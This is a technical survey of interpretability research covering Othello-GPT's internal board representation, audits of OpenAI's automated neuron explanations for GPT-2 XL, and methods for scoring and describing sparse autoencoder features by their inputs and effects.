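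Ablating one of these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average and hardly changed the probabilities of other squares. In the last layer, ablation raised the probability of the move by 15%, so the neurons there seem to suppress moves. Lin and colleagues also found neurons that respond to the number of moves played, regardless of which moves they were. These could help the network because some squares, such as corners, cannot be legal in the first few moves.

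Their best guess was that the network's procedure is "just a bag of independent heuristics", though they could not rule out a compact algorithm alongside it. A bag of heuristics would explain why a network with 25 million weights still occasionally predicts an illegal move, which a short program would never do.

Singh, Wen and colleagues extended this analysis of the released network in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They tried to predict each neuron's activation with a decision tree, which uses the answers to up to four successive yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain square is "mine". In the sixth layer, the trees explained at least 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network continued to predict legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced the activations of well-described neurons with the trees' predictions, but its performance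 dropped sharply when they replaced them with averages.

They also tested whether the neurons do what the trees describe. For each square, they chose two patterns that can make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row, and set the neurons for one of them to zero. If the description is right, this should reduce the move's probability when that pattern is present, but not when only the control pattern is. The table shows how often the probability fell below a given fraction of its original value, for the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 area:

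| Remaining probability | Ablated pattern present | Control pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 7.7% | 0.76% |
| Below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Below 10% | 34.4% | 7.9% |

The neurons clearly matter for the patterns assigned to them, but in about two thirds of cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability without them. Singh and colleagues concluded that they had missed other mechanisms. About half the neurons in the layer also have no good description of this kind, partly because four questions are too few to capture longer patterns.

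One of the missing mechanisms may be in the attention layers. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, proposed that these layers copy the colour of each square from earlier positions, a mechanism that would apply to the whole board instead of one pattern at a time. Maar calls this a rough approximation and considers the results mild evidence against a rule-by-rule account. Maar also proposed, then disproved, a theory of how the MLP layers compute flips.

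### An algorithm that runs in parallel

Finding many local checks does not rule out a general algorithm. A reader commenting on Lin and colleagues' work pointed out that a program that finds legal moves with a few nested loops also performs a long series of local checks when it runs. If a machine did all the checks at once, an observer could mistake them for unrelated rules. The reader suggested asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules. If so, the network might be running one algorithm in parallel.

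Another commenter argued that a transformer of this size may have no better option. It has to check every square within a single pass, and its early layers can use only partly worked-out information, such as rules that are usually right, because they don't have access to the finished boards from previous moves.

These are good reasons not to equate "many local rules" with "no understanding of the game", but they do not show that Othello-GPT's rules form a system. The rule for A4 does not depend on who owns the discs it acts on, so it is not just the flipping rule applied in one place. To support the parallel-algorithm view, researchers would need to show that rules in different places, including their mistakes and corrections, follow a common pattern.

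### Tests that do not depend on a board probe

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) objected to the earlier work's reliance on probes. Probes can pick up spurious correlations, and a separate probe for each square does not show how the squares relate to one another. A network could encode all 64 squares without representing which ones are neighbours.

The seven language models, which ranged from GPT-2 to Mistral and Qwen2.5, were trained on the released games. After training on all the synthetic games, each model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When the task was to predict two moves in a row, models trained from scratch had error rates of 2.8% to 5.5% on synthetic games and above 20% on championship games.

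Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map from one model's final activations to another's. After this alignment, the cosine similarity between pairs of models ranged from 69% to 97%. In the examples they show, the square whose vector was closest to that of the predicted move was next to the predicted square on the board. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probe results.

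The similarity scores are less convincing than they look. They come from models trained on only 20,000 games, which still predicted illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time on synthetic games. Models can therefore score high on similarity without having mastered the rules. Two models could also resemble each other because they both record the list of moves, without representing the board.

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg ran a more controlled test of spatial structure on the released network. They trained a probe that combines one vector for each square with one for each state ("mine", "theirs" or empty). It matched the 99% accuracy of ordinary linear probes with little more than half as many parameters. About 60% of the nearest neighbours among the square vectors were also neighbours on the board.

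Some of this structure could come from the games, because nearby discs tend to change together. To test this, the researchers trained the same probe on artificial activations that encoded real boards with random vectors. Distances on the board explained 54% of the variation in similarity between squares for Othello-GPT and 24% for the artificial activations. The network thus seems to add spatial structure beyond what the games produce, although the researchers do not claim that it uses separate vectors for squares and states.

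In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) tested behaviour instead of activations. A network that tracks the board should allow the same continuations after different openings that lead to the same board, and different continuations when two boards permit different ones. They applied these tests to both of Li and colleagues' networks. The one trained on synthetic games did well, but the one trained on championship games failed to allow the same continuations for most pairs of openings that led to the same board.

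Another test replaced some of the networks' chosen moves with other legal moves. The synthetic-game network still produced nearly perfect games, which is good evidence that it represents the board consistently. The championship network failed immediately. The two networks had scored similarly on older tests, which check whether the next move is legal and probe for the board state.

### What "world model" can mean here

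Some of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) uses the term for an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state of the game, as distinct from a model of how that state changes after each move. Othello-GPT has a world model in the first sense, since researchers can read its internal board state, edit it and predict the effects. Whether it also has general rules for updating the board is a separate question.

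Chawla and colleagues trained new networks on mixtures of Othello and games with altered rules. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. Directions learned from ordinary Othello could be used to edit the variant's board almost as well as directions learned from the variant. By changing activations in the middle layers, the researchers could also switch which game's rules the network applied to an ambiguous list of moves. This suggests that the networks use the same board representation across games and keep track of the rules separately. However, the representations of the two games differed most at the squares where their rules conflict most often, as one would also expect if the networks used a collection of local rules.

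*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) offers a more favourable interpretation, in which Othello-GPT learns a hidden model of the board and the rules. This model includes the activations and the pathways through which they affect the predictions. On this view, the pathways can consist of one rule or a thousand, as long as they respond correctly to the board. The released network meets this standard in most positions. Cao and colleagues also found that linear probes on its activations could separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish different kinds of rule violation.

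A more sceptical reading is that the network learns only as much of the board as its task requires. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa and colleagues, 2025) trained a new network on 1 million games and then fine-tuned it to output the board. The network often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the true one. The end-game results fit this reading too. But this network saw far fewer games than the released one. Fine-tuning also shows what a network learns easily from new examples, which may differ from what its activations already contain.

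Retraining could help show how general the rules are. If each rule applies to only one place on the board, a network that never sees a pattern along one edge during training should fail to recognise it there, even if it has seen the same pattern along the other edges. Li and colleagues' experiment without C5 openings doesn't test this, because the same patterns could still occur in games that opened differently.

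## OpenAI's neuron explanations tested against neuron activity

Researchers traditionally worked out what a neuron responds to by reading examples of text that activate it, which is impractical for the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. In May 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for every neuron, such as "days of the week" or "color-related words", and to help score the explanations. Outside researchers have since used the released data to check whether neurons with high scores behave as their explanations describe.

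### How the explanation score works

According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), the researchers first ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the model's training data through the network and picked the five that activated the neuron most strongly. GPT-4 received these excerpts as a list of tokens, each followed by the neuron's activation, and wrote a short description of the pattern.

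In the next step, called simulation, GPT-4 received the explanation and some other excerpts, this time without activations, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The simulated activation is the average of the eleven whole numbers on this scale, weighted by the probability GPT-4 gives to each. For example, if GPT-4 gives 0 and 8 a probability of 50% each, the simulated activation is 4.

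The explanation score is the correlation between simulated and real activations:

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²]

Here, a is the real activation on a token, s is the simulated activation, ā and s̄ are their averages, and the sums cover every token in all the excerpts. The score is 1 if the simulated activations rise and fall in exact proportion to the real ones, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. The square of the score is the share of the variation in the neuron's activity that the simulation accounts for, so a score of 0.8 means 64%.

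The choice of excerpts mattered. Five of the ten excerpts used for scoring contain some of the neuron's highest activations, and the other five are random. Most neurons activate rarely, so a purely random sample would contain little activity to predict, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in their course notes *Automated Interpretability*. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, which a short explanation cannot cover. Including the top excerpts tests whether the explanation at least captures the strongest responses.

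### What OpenAI claimed

OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring 0.8 or higher, meaning that, by GPT-4's assessment, the explanations cover most of what makes the neuron respond strongly. It acknowledged that the "vast majority" of explanations scored poorly, that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4's explanations were still worse than those written by people. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147, according to Atkinson and Feucht. Scores were lower in later layers and dropped sharply for larger models.

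OpenAI also warned that even a high-scoring explanation only describes a correlation and could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. The paper's contributions list credits co-author Leo Gao with first noticing that the explanations were too broad.

### The audit on new sentences

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured how serious these problems are among the best explanations. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. They took each explanation to mean that the neuron activates on all text that fits the explanation and on no other text, and they counted any activation above zero. They also tested whether the neurons influence the model's output in the way the explanations suggest, but the results reported here concern only when the neurons activate.

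The researchers tested each explanation for two kinds of error, using different sentences for each. To find text that fits the explanation but does not activate the neuron, they asked GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that match the explanation and write a sentence around each. To find text that activates the neuron but does not fit the explanation, they searched a large corpus for words that activate the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 which of them match the explanation.

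They summarised the results with two measures:

precision = matching strings that activate the neuron / all matching strings

recall = matching strings that activate the neuron / all strings that activate the neuron

Precision was 0.64 on average, so the neuron stayed inactive in more than a third of the cases where its explanation predicted activity. Recall was 0.50, so half of the strings that activated the neuron did not fit its explanation. The average F1 score, which combines the two and is low if either is low, was 0.56.

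The explanation "days of the week" had both kinds of error. Its neuron did not activate on "Thursday" in a sentence beginning "Thursday is usually reserved for grocery", but did activate on names of internet platforms such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on". Huang and colleagues noticed that the days it missed did not follow "on", so the neuron seems to respond partly to that preposition. This cannot be the whole pattern, since the neuron also activated on a sentence with "every Wednesday evening".

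Another neuron had the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as "negligible impact" and "drastic impact", and found that the neuron responded about as strongly to big changes as to small ones. Of the 100 explanations they inspected that missed some of the text that activates the neuron, at least six involved opposites like these. Most of the missed text was unrelated to the explanation but formed a coherent concept of its own, which suggests that these neurons respond to several different things.

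### Comparison with random neurons

The explanations do contain real information. When Huang and colleagues paired each one with a random neuron from the same layer, the F1 score was 0.00. They then trained linear probes to predict whether a string matches an explanation, using the activations of either random neurons or the neurons with the most similar explanations. The table shows the F1 scores:

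| Neurons used | Random neurons | Neurons chosen by explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, without a probe | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| 1, with a probe | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 2, with a probe | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 4, with a probe | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 16, with a probe | 0.69 | 0.73 |

A probe on 16 random neurons does better than the single neuron that GPT-4 rated as well explained. Information about these concepts therefore seems to be spread across many neurons in a layer, and the advantage of choosing neurons by their explanations shrinks as the probe uses more neurons.

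The explanation score also didn't predict which of the 300 explanations were accurate. Its correlation with F1 was −0.1, with a standard error of about 0.06 for a sample of this size, so the true correlation could well be zero. But all 300 explanations scored between 0.8 and 1, and a relationship is harder to detect within such a narrow range. The result therefore doesn't rule out that explanations scoring 0.8 are more accurate than those scoring 0.1.

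### How a wrong explanation can score well

Huang and colleagues used a simple example to show how the same explanation can score well under OpenAI's scoring method and poorly in their audit. In the example, a neuron activates only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". On a test with equal numbers of both years, the explanation's precision is 0.5.

OpenAI's scoring is unlikely to reveal the error. The five top excerpts all contain "2000", where the explanation is right. The mistake affects the score only if "2001" turns up in one of the five random excerpts. If a share p of all excerpts contains "2001", the probability of this is

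1 − (1 − p)⁵

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", p is 0.001 and the probability that at least one of five random excerpts contains it is about 0.5%. The wrong explanation could then get a perfect score 199 times out of 200. The researchers would need about 3,000 random excerpts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one "2001". Texts that mention one year often mention the next, so "2001" could also appear in the top excerpts, a possibility this example leaves out.

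Even if the excerpts exposed the error, the score would not fall much. Suppose the neuron activates on only five of the 640 tokens in ten 64-token excerpts, all five are "2000", and the activation is equally strong on each. If GPT-4 predicts that activation for these five tokens and for one "2001", the correlation is still 0.91. It drops below 0.8 only when GPT-4 wrongly predicts the activation for three tokens.

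Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that this is a general weakness of scoring on a mixture of top and random excerpts. They used two checks to test 18 ways of scoring explanations. Both checks start with a correct explanation. One makes it too broad by adding random inputs until it covers twice as many, and the other makes it too narrow by removing half of the inputs it covers. A reliable score should fall in both cases.

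Oikarinen and colleagues found that making an explanation too broad lowered the ordinary correlation for 99.9% of the neurons they tested, but for only 60% when they calculated it on half top-activating and half random inputs. They say this explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for explanations that OpenAI had scored highly. The problem comes from how the inputs were sampled, since correlation passed both checks on randomly chosen inputs. Correlation was also the best of the measures they compared at identifying the correct explanation for neurons whose function was already known.

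### How far the audit can be trusted

In their audit, Huang and colleagues tested a stronger claim than OpenAI made. OpenAI's high scores concern a neuron's strongest activity, but the audit gave an activation barely above zero the same weight as a very strong one, so a weak response to an unrelated word counted as a full error.

A higher threshold could have improved recall, because weak responses to unrelated words would no longer count. It could not have improved precision, because the number of matching strings would stay the same and the number of those that activate the neuron could not rise. The table above also suggests that the threshold has a small effect, since a probe on a single neuron can learn its own threshold, and this raised F1 only from 0.56 to 0.60.

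Another possible objection is that GPT-3.5 wrote many of the test sentences, which are short and simple, while a neuron may respond to a word only in contexts more typical of web pages. But if a neuron responds only in certain contexts, an explanation that mentions just the word is incomplete. Huang and colleagues also checked the sentences by hand, found that more than 95% were valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones, so faulty sentences cannot account for most of the errors.

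The lists from GPT-3.5 give rare words as much weight as common ones. For example, the neuron explained as "color-related words" activated on a sentence with violet and pink but not on one with magenta. On ordinary text, where magenta is rare, the same explanation would be wrong less often. An explanation that is right about common words may be good enough for browsing neurons, but someone who relies on a neuron to detect a concept also needs to know about the exceptions.

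Ambiguous wording also makes the explanations harder to evaluate. More than 30% of the explanations in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to", and it is often unclear how much this covers. "Mentions of pizza and related food items" could include all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. Another explanation, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", may or may not include question marks. A broad interpretation makes it easier to find matching text that does not activate the neuron, while a narrow one leaves more of the neuron's activity unexplained.

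Explanations about the form of words, such as their spelling, leave less room for interpretation. Their average precision was 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the others. The vagueness of the other explanations may account for part of this difference, but neurons that respond to spelling may also be simpler to describe. Even for explanations about form, more than a fifth of the predicted activations did not occur.

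Counting activations above zero makes sense for GPT-2, but not for many newer models. In those models, each neuron multiplies two numbers computed from its input, and either can be positive or negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), who built the tool *GLUScope* to examine such neurons, show that the four combinations of signs can correspond to quite different patterns. When both numbers were negative, one neuron in the language model OLMo activated most clearly before the word "again". The product is positive whether both numbers are negative or both are positive, but they found no obvious pattern when both were positive. Repeating the audit on such a model would require treating the combinations separately.

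### The activation error in OpenAI's data

The activations in OpenAI's dataset contain small errors, which the company announced on 30 August 2023. It had used an optimised variant of GELU, the nonlinear function in GPT-2's neurons, instead of the original. According to the readme on Ecosyste.ms, the median error for GPT-2 small was 0.0090, and one activation in a hundred was off by more than 0.0839. The readme has no such figures for GPT-2 XL, the model in the paper, which has four times as many layers, so small differences can build up more.

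GPT-4 wrote the explanations from these slightly wrong activations, and the scores compare its predictions with them. The errors probably have little effect on most high-scoring explanations, because those depend on strong activations. For a neuron that peaks at 5, one step on the scale from 0 to 10 equals 0.5, and 99% of activations are off by less than about a sixth of that. The errors are more likely to matter for neurons with weak activations and for studies that use the exact values in the files.

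The correction does not explain the results of the audit. The sentences from GPT-3.5 are not in OpenAI's files, so Huang and colleagues had to run GPT-2 XL on them themselves. GELU multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1, so an activation is above zero exactly when the input is. Swapping one GELU variant for another can change whether an activation is above zero only by slightly altering what later layers receive, and only if the activation was already close to zero. The error could have affected which neurons scored just above 0.8 and so qualified for the audit, but not whether a neuron activates on "Thursday".

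### Better prompts for the same score

Lee and colleagues used the released code to test whether GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 would write better explanations from a more readable prompt. The original prompt lists an activation after every token and averages 2,338 tokens. Their simplest alternative shows the plain text, then lists the tokens with high activations, and takes 959 tokens.

With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, this raised the average score on randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the scores were 0.121 and 0.124, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers used a version of GPT-3.5 for the simulations because OpenAI's paid interface did not provide the token probabilities they needed from GPT-4, so their scores are not directly comparable with the original ones.

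Five of the paper's authors also rated explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. They judged each explanation by looking at the neuron's activations in OpenAI's online viewer. GPT-4's explanations from the original prompt averaged 4.37, which seems inconsistent with the audit, even for neurons that OpenAI had scored above 0.35. The rating method may explain the difference. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that people who see only the inputs that activate a neuron most cannot notice that an explanation is too broad. *Beyond Top Activations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, describes this as a common cause of unreliable results in crowdsourced evaluations.

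### Cheaper scores for sparse autoencoder features

Much of the later work explains features instead of neurons. Researchers find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. Each direction is a feature, and researchers hope it will have a single meaning, which many neurons lack. A model can have millions of features, so the cost of scoring their explanations matters.

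In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI proposed two cheaper tests. In detection, a language model receives an explanation and several passages and predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model receives passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether those tokens activate the feature. Both tests require yes-or-no answers instead of a number for every token. With the model GPT-4o mini, scoring a million features cost about $125, compared with $4,700 for simulation.

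The average of the two new scores correlated at 0.61 with the simulation score, so they measure something similar but not the same. EleutherAI criticised simulation for being too lenient towards broad explanations. In its example, a feature activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but the explanation "the word stop" could still score highly. EleutherAI acknowledged that its own tests have a similar problem, because random passages that don't activate the feature rarely contain a near miss that would expose a broad explanation.

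According to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), simulation is still the most common automated way to evaluate explanations, although a high score may partly reflect the simulator's own ability to guess patterns. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) used it to grade models trained to describe their own features. *NeuronScope* (2026) adapts it to neurons with several meanings by dividing a neuron's activity into groups and looking for a separate explanation for each. In 2026, Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, still displayed explanations generated with OpenAI's original style of prompt.

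### Scores without the explanation

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) reanalyzed OpenAI's stored data to find out how much of a score could come from the test's design. For 400 neurons from the release, GPT-4's simulated activations had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real ones. Chen compared this with a rule that ignores the explanation and the text. It predicts an activation of 1 for every token in the five top excerpts, which come first in OpenAI's files, and 0 for every other token.

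This rule scored 0.227 and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. The rule had an advantage because it used the order of the excerpts, which GPT-4 did not know. Still, a rule can outscore GPT-4 just by telling top excerpts from random ones, without identifying any token that activates the neuron.

The explanations were still informative. Chen repeated the simulation with Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers. It scored 0.197 with the real explanations and 0.017 when Chen shuffled them between neurons. The score can therefore show that an explanation is better than a random one, but its size is a poor measure of how well the explanation describes the neuron's activity token by token.

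Fuzzing also has a shortcut, which is to count the marked tokens. In the tests of GPT-2 small's features stored on Neuronpedia, passages with wrong marks had 3.6 marked tokens on average, and those with correct marks had 1.9. Chen wrote a rule that only counts the marks and is given the number in the wrong passages. It achieved a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on correct and wrong passages) of 0.969, while the language models that read the explanations achieved 0.838. When Chen removed the difference in the number of marks, the score of one of these models, Llama 3.1 70B, hardly changed, so it had apparently not been using the shortcut. Chen found no proof that the shortcut had distorted published rankings of features.

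Rankings can also be unreliable for other reasons. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that scores depended more on the scoring settings than on the design of the sparse autoencoder, and that fuzzing was the least stable of the four measures tested. Chen also cites Heap and colleagues (2026), who found that features from transformers with random weights score nearly as well as features from trained ones. Chen recommends publishing each score next to the best result a rule can achieve on the same test without the explanation.

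## OpenAI's neuron explanations tested for effects on output

A neuron can respond to a concept without affecting how the model uses that concept. Huang and colleagues therefore ran a second test of OpenAI's explanations by changing neurons' activations and checking whether GPT-2 XL's output changed as expected from the explanations.

The researchers illustrate the method with a neuron whose explanation is about years. They run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation. They then run the model on "The year after 2023 is", which it would normally complete with "2024", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded value. If the model relies on this neuron to represent the year, it should now answer "2001". If it still answers "2024", the neuron does not encode the year in a form the model uses for this task.

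This is activation patching, which the paper calls an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how often it works. The source is the sentence that supplies the activation:

IIA = pairs of sentences where the output changes to the source's answer / all pairs

If the two sentences have the same answer, keeping that answer also counts as a success. Researchers can also replace the activations of many neurons at once. IIA@K is the accuracy after replacing the activations of the top K% of neurons in a ranking, such as the 10% whose explanations best match a concept. Comparing IIA@K across rankings of the same neurons shows which ranking best identifies neurons that influence the output.

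### Twelve tasks and three rankings

Huang and colleagues chose six concepts that together cover about 80,000 explanations, or 27% of the total, and designed two tasks for each:

| Concept | Share of explanations | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Converting units; comparing two numbers |
| Verbs | 9% | Choosing a tense; telling whether a verb takes an object |
| Locations | 4% | Naming a capital; naming a landmark's city |
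| Names of people | 1% | Choosing "he" or "she"; recalling a person's position |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Choosing a tense; working out the next day |
| Plural endings | 0.1% | Matching a verb to its subject; matching a pronoun to its noun |

Each task had a sentence template and at least 30 words or phrases to fill it, all of which GPT-2 XL handled correctly. The researchers paired the completed sentences at random to get 256 test pairs. In the first 24 layers, they replaced activations at the word that expresses the concept, such as "Canada" in "The capital of Canada is". In later layers, they replaced them at the last token.

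The researchers ranked the neurons in three ways: by GPT-4's explanations and scores, at random, and by measured correlation with the concept. In the correlation ranking, neurons ranked higher if they activated strongly on words expressing the concept and weakly on the other words in the test sentences.

On most tasks, using the explanations to choose which neurons to edit worked about as well as choosing at random. The only exception was numbers, where the explanations beat random choice but did far worse than the correlation ranking.

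Replacing the activations of all the neurons changed the output on every task. The effect was especially strong in the first layer, while neurons in the middle and later layers had an effect only when the researchers changed several consecutive layers together. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation, about 1,280 neurons, accounted for 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task where changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

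The comparison somewhat favoured the correlation ranking, which used the test sentences themselves, while GPT-4 had written its explanations from other text. The explanation ranking also had few relevant explanations to use for rare concepts. Time expressions feature in 0.3% of explanations, or about 19 neurons in an average layer, so most of the 64 neurons in a layer's top 1% would have explanations about something else. This is less of a problem for verbs and locations, which feature in hundreds of explanations per layer.

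### Which claim the test refuted

When OpenAI announced its neuron explanations, it noted that they cover only how a neuron responds to the input text, "without saying anything about its downstream effects". It gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might help the model start the next word with a capital letter or help it count sentences.

The intervention test therefore can't refute OpenAI's claim about what activates the neurons. The evidence against that claim comes from Huang and colleagues' other test, in which the explanations often failed to predict when a neuron was active. The interventions refute a different claim, that the explanations show which neurons the model uses to process a concept. Even a correct explanation of what activates a neuron is not a reason to expect that editing the neuron will change how the model handles the concept.

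The refutation is stronger for the explanations as a whole than for any one of them, because a particular neuron might matter in a task that nobody tried. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, and would count success on a single task as strong evidence for an explanation, while each failure only reduces confidence in it.

OpenAI had also developed a test that intervenes on neurons, called ablation scoring. It replaces a neuron's real activations with the ones GPT-4 predicts from the explanation, then measures how much the model's output probabilities change. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the formula is:

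ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations / change with the neuron's average activation)

The ablation score is 1 if replacing a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones leaves the model's output unchanged, and 0 if it changes the output as much as replacing them with the neuron's average activation does. Ablation scoring took a lot of computation, so OpenAI mostly used the explanation score instead, after finding that it was a reasonable substitute.

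Even a perfect ablation score would not reveal what a neuron does. If GPT-4 predicted exactly when the full-stop neuron activates, its predictions still would not show whether the neuron affects capital letters or sentence counting. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same distinction for a newer method that checks descriptions by reconstructing activations from them. A description can be good enough to reconstruct an activation and still be wrong about the activation's role in producing the output.

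### Wording, single neurons and the choice of tasks

The poor results could be due to the wording of the explanations, the use of individual neurons as the unit of explanation, or the choice of tasks. The correlation ranking helps separate these possibilities because it used the same neurons and tasks as the explanation ranking but no verbal descriptions. It did much better, so some neurons in these layers did influence the output, and the explanations failed to identify them.

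One possible reason is vague wording, which also made the explanations hard to test against neuron activity. The same words can describe neurons with different functions. For instance, "numerical values" could describe both a first-layer neuron that detects a number and a middle-layer neuron that helps compare two numbers.

Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations could use a restricted form of English, but readers would need training to understand them. They consider a programming language a better choice because its meaning is already precise. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) took up the idea of a structured language for describing features. A formal language would remove ambiguity, but it would not correct an explanation in which GPT-4 misidentifies what a neuron responds to. The experiment does not show how much of the failure was due to vagueness and how much to such mistakes.

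The wording of the explanations can't explain why no single neuron changed the output, because a neuron's effect doesn't depend on its explanation. Huang and colleagues concluded that individual neurons are not the best unit for understanding a model's behaviour.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, used IIA to compare different units. In one task, the model completes prompts such as "Paris is on the continent of". An intervention should change one property of the city, such as its continent, without affecting the others. The table shows the accuracy for the language model Gemma 2, in per cent, averaged over layers:

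| Unit of intervention | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained on the task | 75 | 57 | 62 |
| Selected coordinates | 66 | 53 | 54 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 64 | 49 | 53 |
| The whole vector | 48 | 49 | 45 |

Trained directions did best, as expected, since the researchers had optimised them for this measure. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary coordinates of the residual stream. Because the comparison used the residual stream, the results do not directly concern the MLP neurons that GPT-4 explained. A linear direction may not be the best unit either. Methods with nonlinear transformations brought substantial improvements in a 2025 competition based on the benchmark, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

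Newer evidence also favours neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to match verbs to their subjects. They estimated each neuron's effect on the output from gradients instead of relying on descriptions. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly.

They also found a single neuron with a clear effect. It matters for 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", and its automatically generated description mentions the word "is" in connection with state capitals. By scaling its activation, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas, in most of the questions.

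This result shows that a single neuron can affect the output and that its description can be related to its role. It is compatible with the earlier result for GPT-2 XL, because Llama is a different model and scaling an activation is less demanding than an interchange intervention, which must produce one particular answer. Arora and colleagues found the neuron by its effect and only then looked at its description. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), groups neurons automatically and describes each group instead of each neuron.

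The tasks also tested for more than the explanations describe. Huang and colleagues paired sentences that both contained an example of the concept, such as two countries, so a neuron could pass only if it represented which country was mentioned. A neuron that activates equally on every country would fit the explanation "countries" perfectly, but replacing its activation on Canada with its activation on France would change nothing.

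This may partly explain why single neurons failed, but not why the explanations did so much worse than the correlation ranking. That ranking also favoured neurons that respond to the concept in general, yet replacing enough of them changed the answers, so their activations must have differed between examples of the concept.

### Describing features by their effects

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) cited Huang and colleagues' result as a reason to consider a feature's effect on the output. They proposed two ways to describe what a feature does, using "feature" for both neurons and the directions found by sparse autoencoders.

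One method, VocabProj, scores each token in the vocabulary by multiplying the feature's vector by the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits. The feature should promote the highest-scoring tokens. The other method, TokenChange, sets the feature to a high value while the model processes 32 random passages and records which tokens' logits change the most. In both cases, GPT-4o mini turns the list of tokens into a description.

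To test a description, the researchers amplified the feature it described, a technique known as steering, while the model continued prompts such as "I think". They did the same with two random features. A language model then judged which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

The researchers tested about 12,000 features from four models, including GPT-2 small. Descriptions based on activating text were better at predicting what activates a feature, while output-based descriptions were better at predicting its effects. The differences were often large, reaching 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining both kinds of information usually gave the best results on both tests. Effects were harder to describe for features in MLP layers, where the judge was right 45% to 50% of the time, compared with about 66% for features in the residual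 stream.

One feature activated on text about business competition but promoted words about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". The researchers compared input-based and output-based descriptions by hand for 100 features. The descriptions were similar for 41% and unrelated for 13%. For the rest, they either complemented each other or the output-based one was more general. Output-based descriptions can only express what a list of tokens conveys, so a feature that tracks a word's position in the text, for example, would be hard to describe this way.

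Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, avoided verbal descriptions because of the errors that Huang and colleagues had found. They represented each feature by the 20 tokens that its vector promotes most. To measure its effect, they amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and took the highest-ranked of these tokens. If p is the token's probability, r its rank and V the size of the vocabulary, they computed

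P = (1 − r/V) × p

with and without amplification. The difference is the feature's output score. Its input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are also among the 20 promoted ones.

Of 6,800 features from two Gemma 2 models, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in early layers mostly had high input scores, and those in late layers mostly had high output scores. For example, a feature in layer 8 activated on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat the word "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

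Selecting features by output score also improved steering. In Arad and colleagues' runs on the benchmark AxBench, excluding features with an output score below 0.1 raised the average result from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 (a factor of 1.9) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31 (a factor of 1.2). They report a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to the lower scores that AxBench's creators had published for sparse autoencoders. Prompting the model instead of steering it still worked much better, scoring more than 1.07 in both layers.

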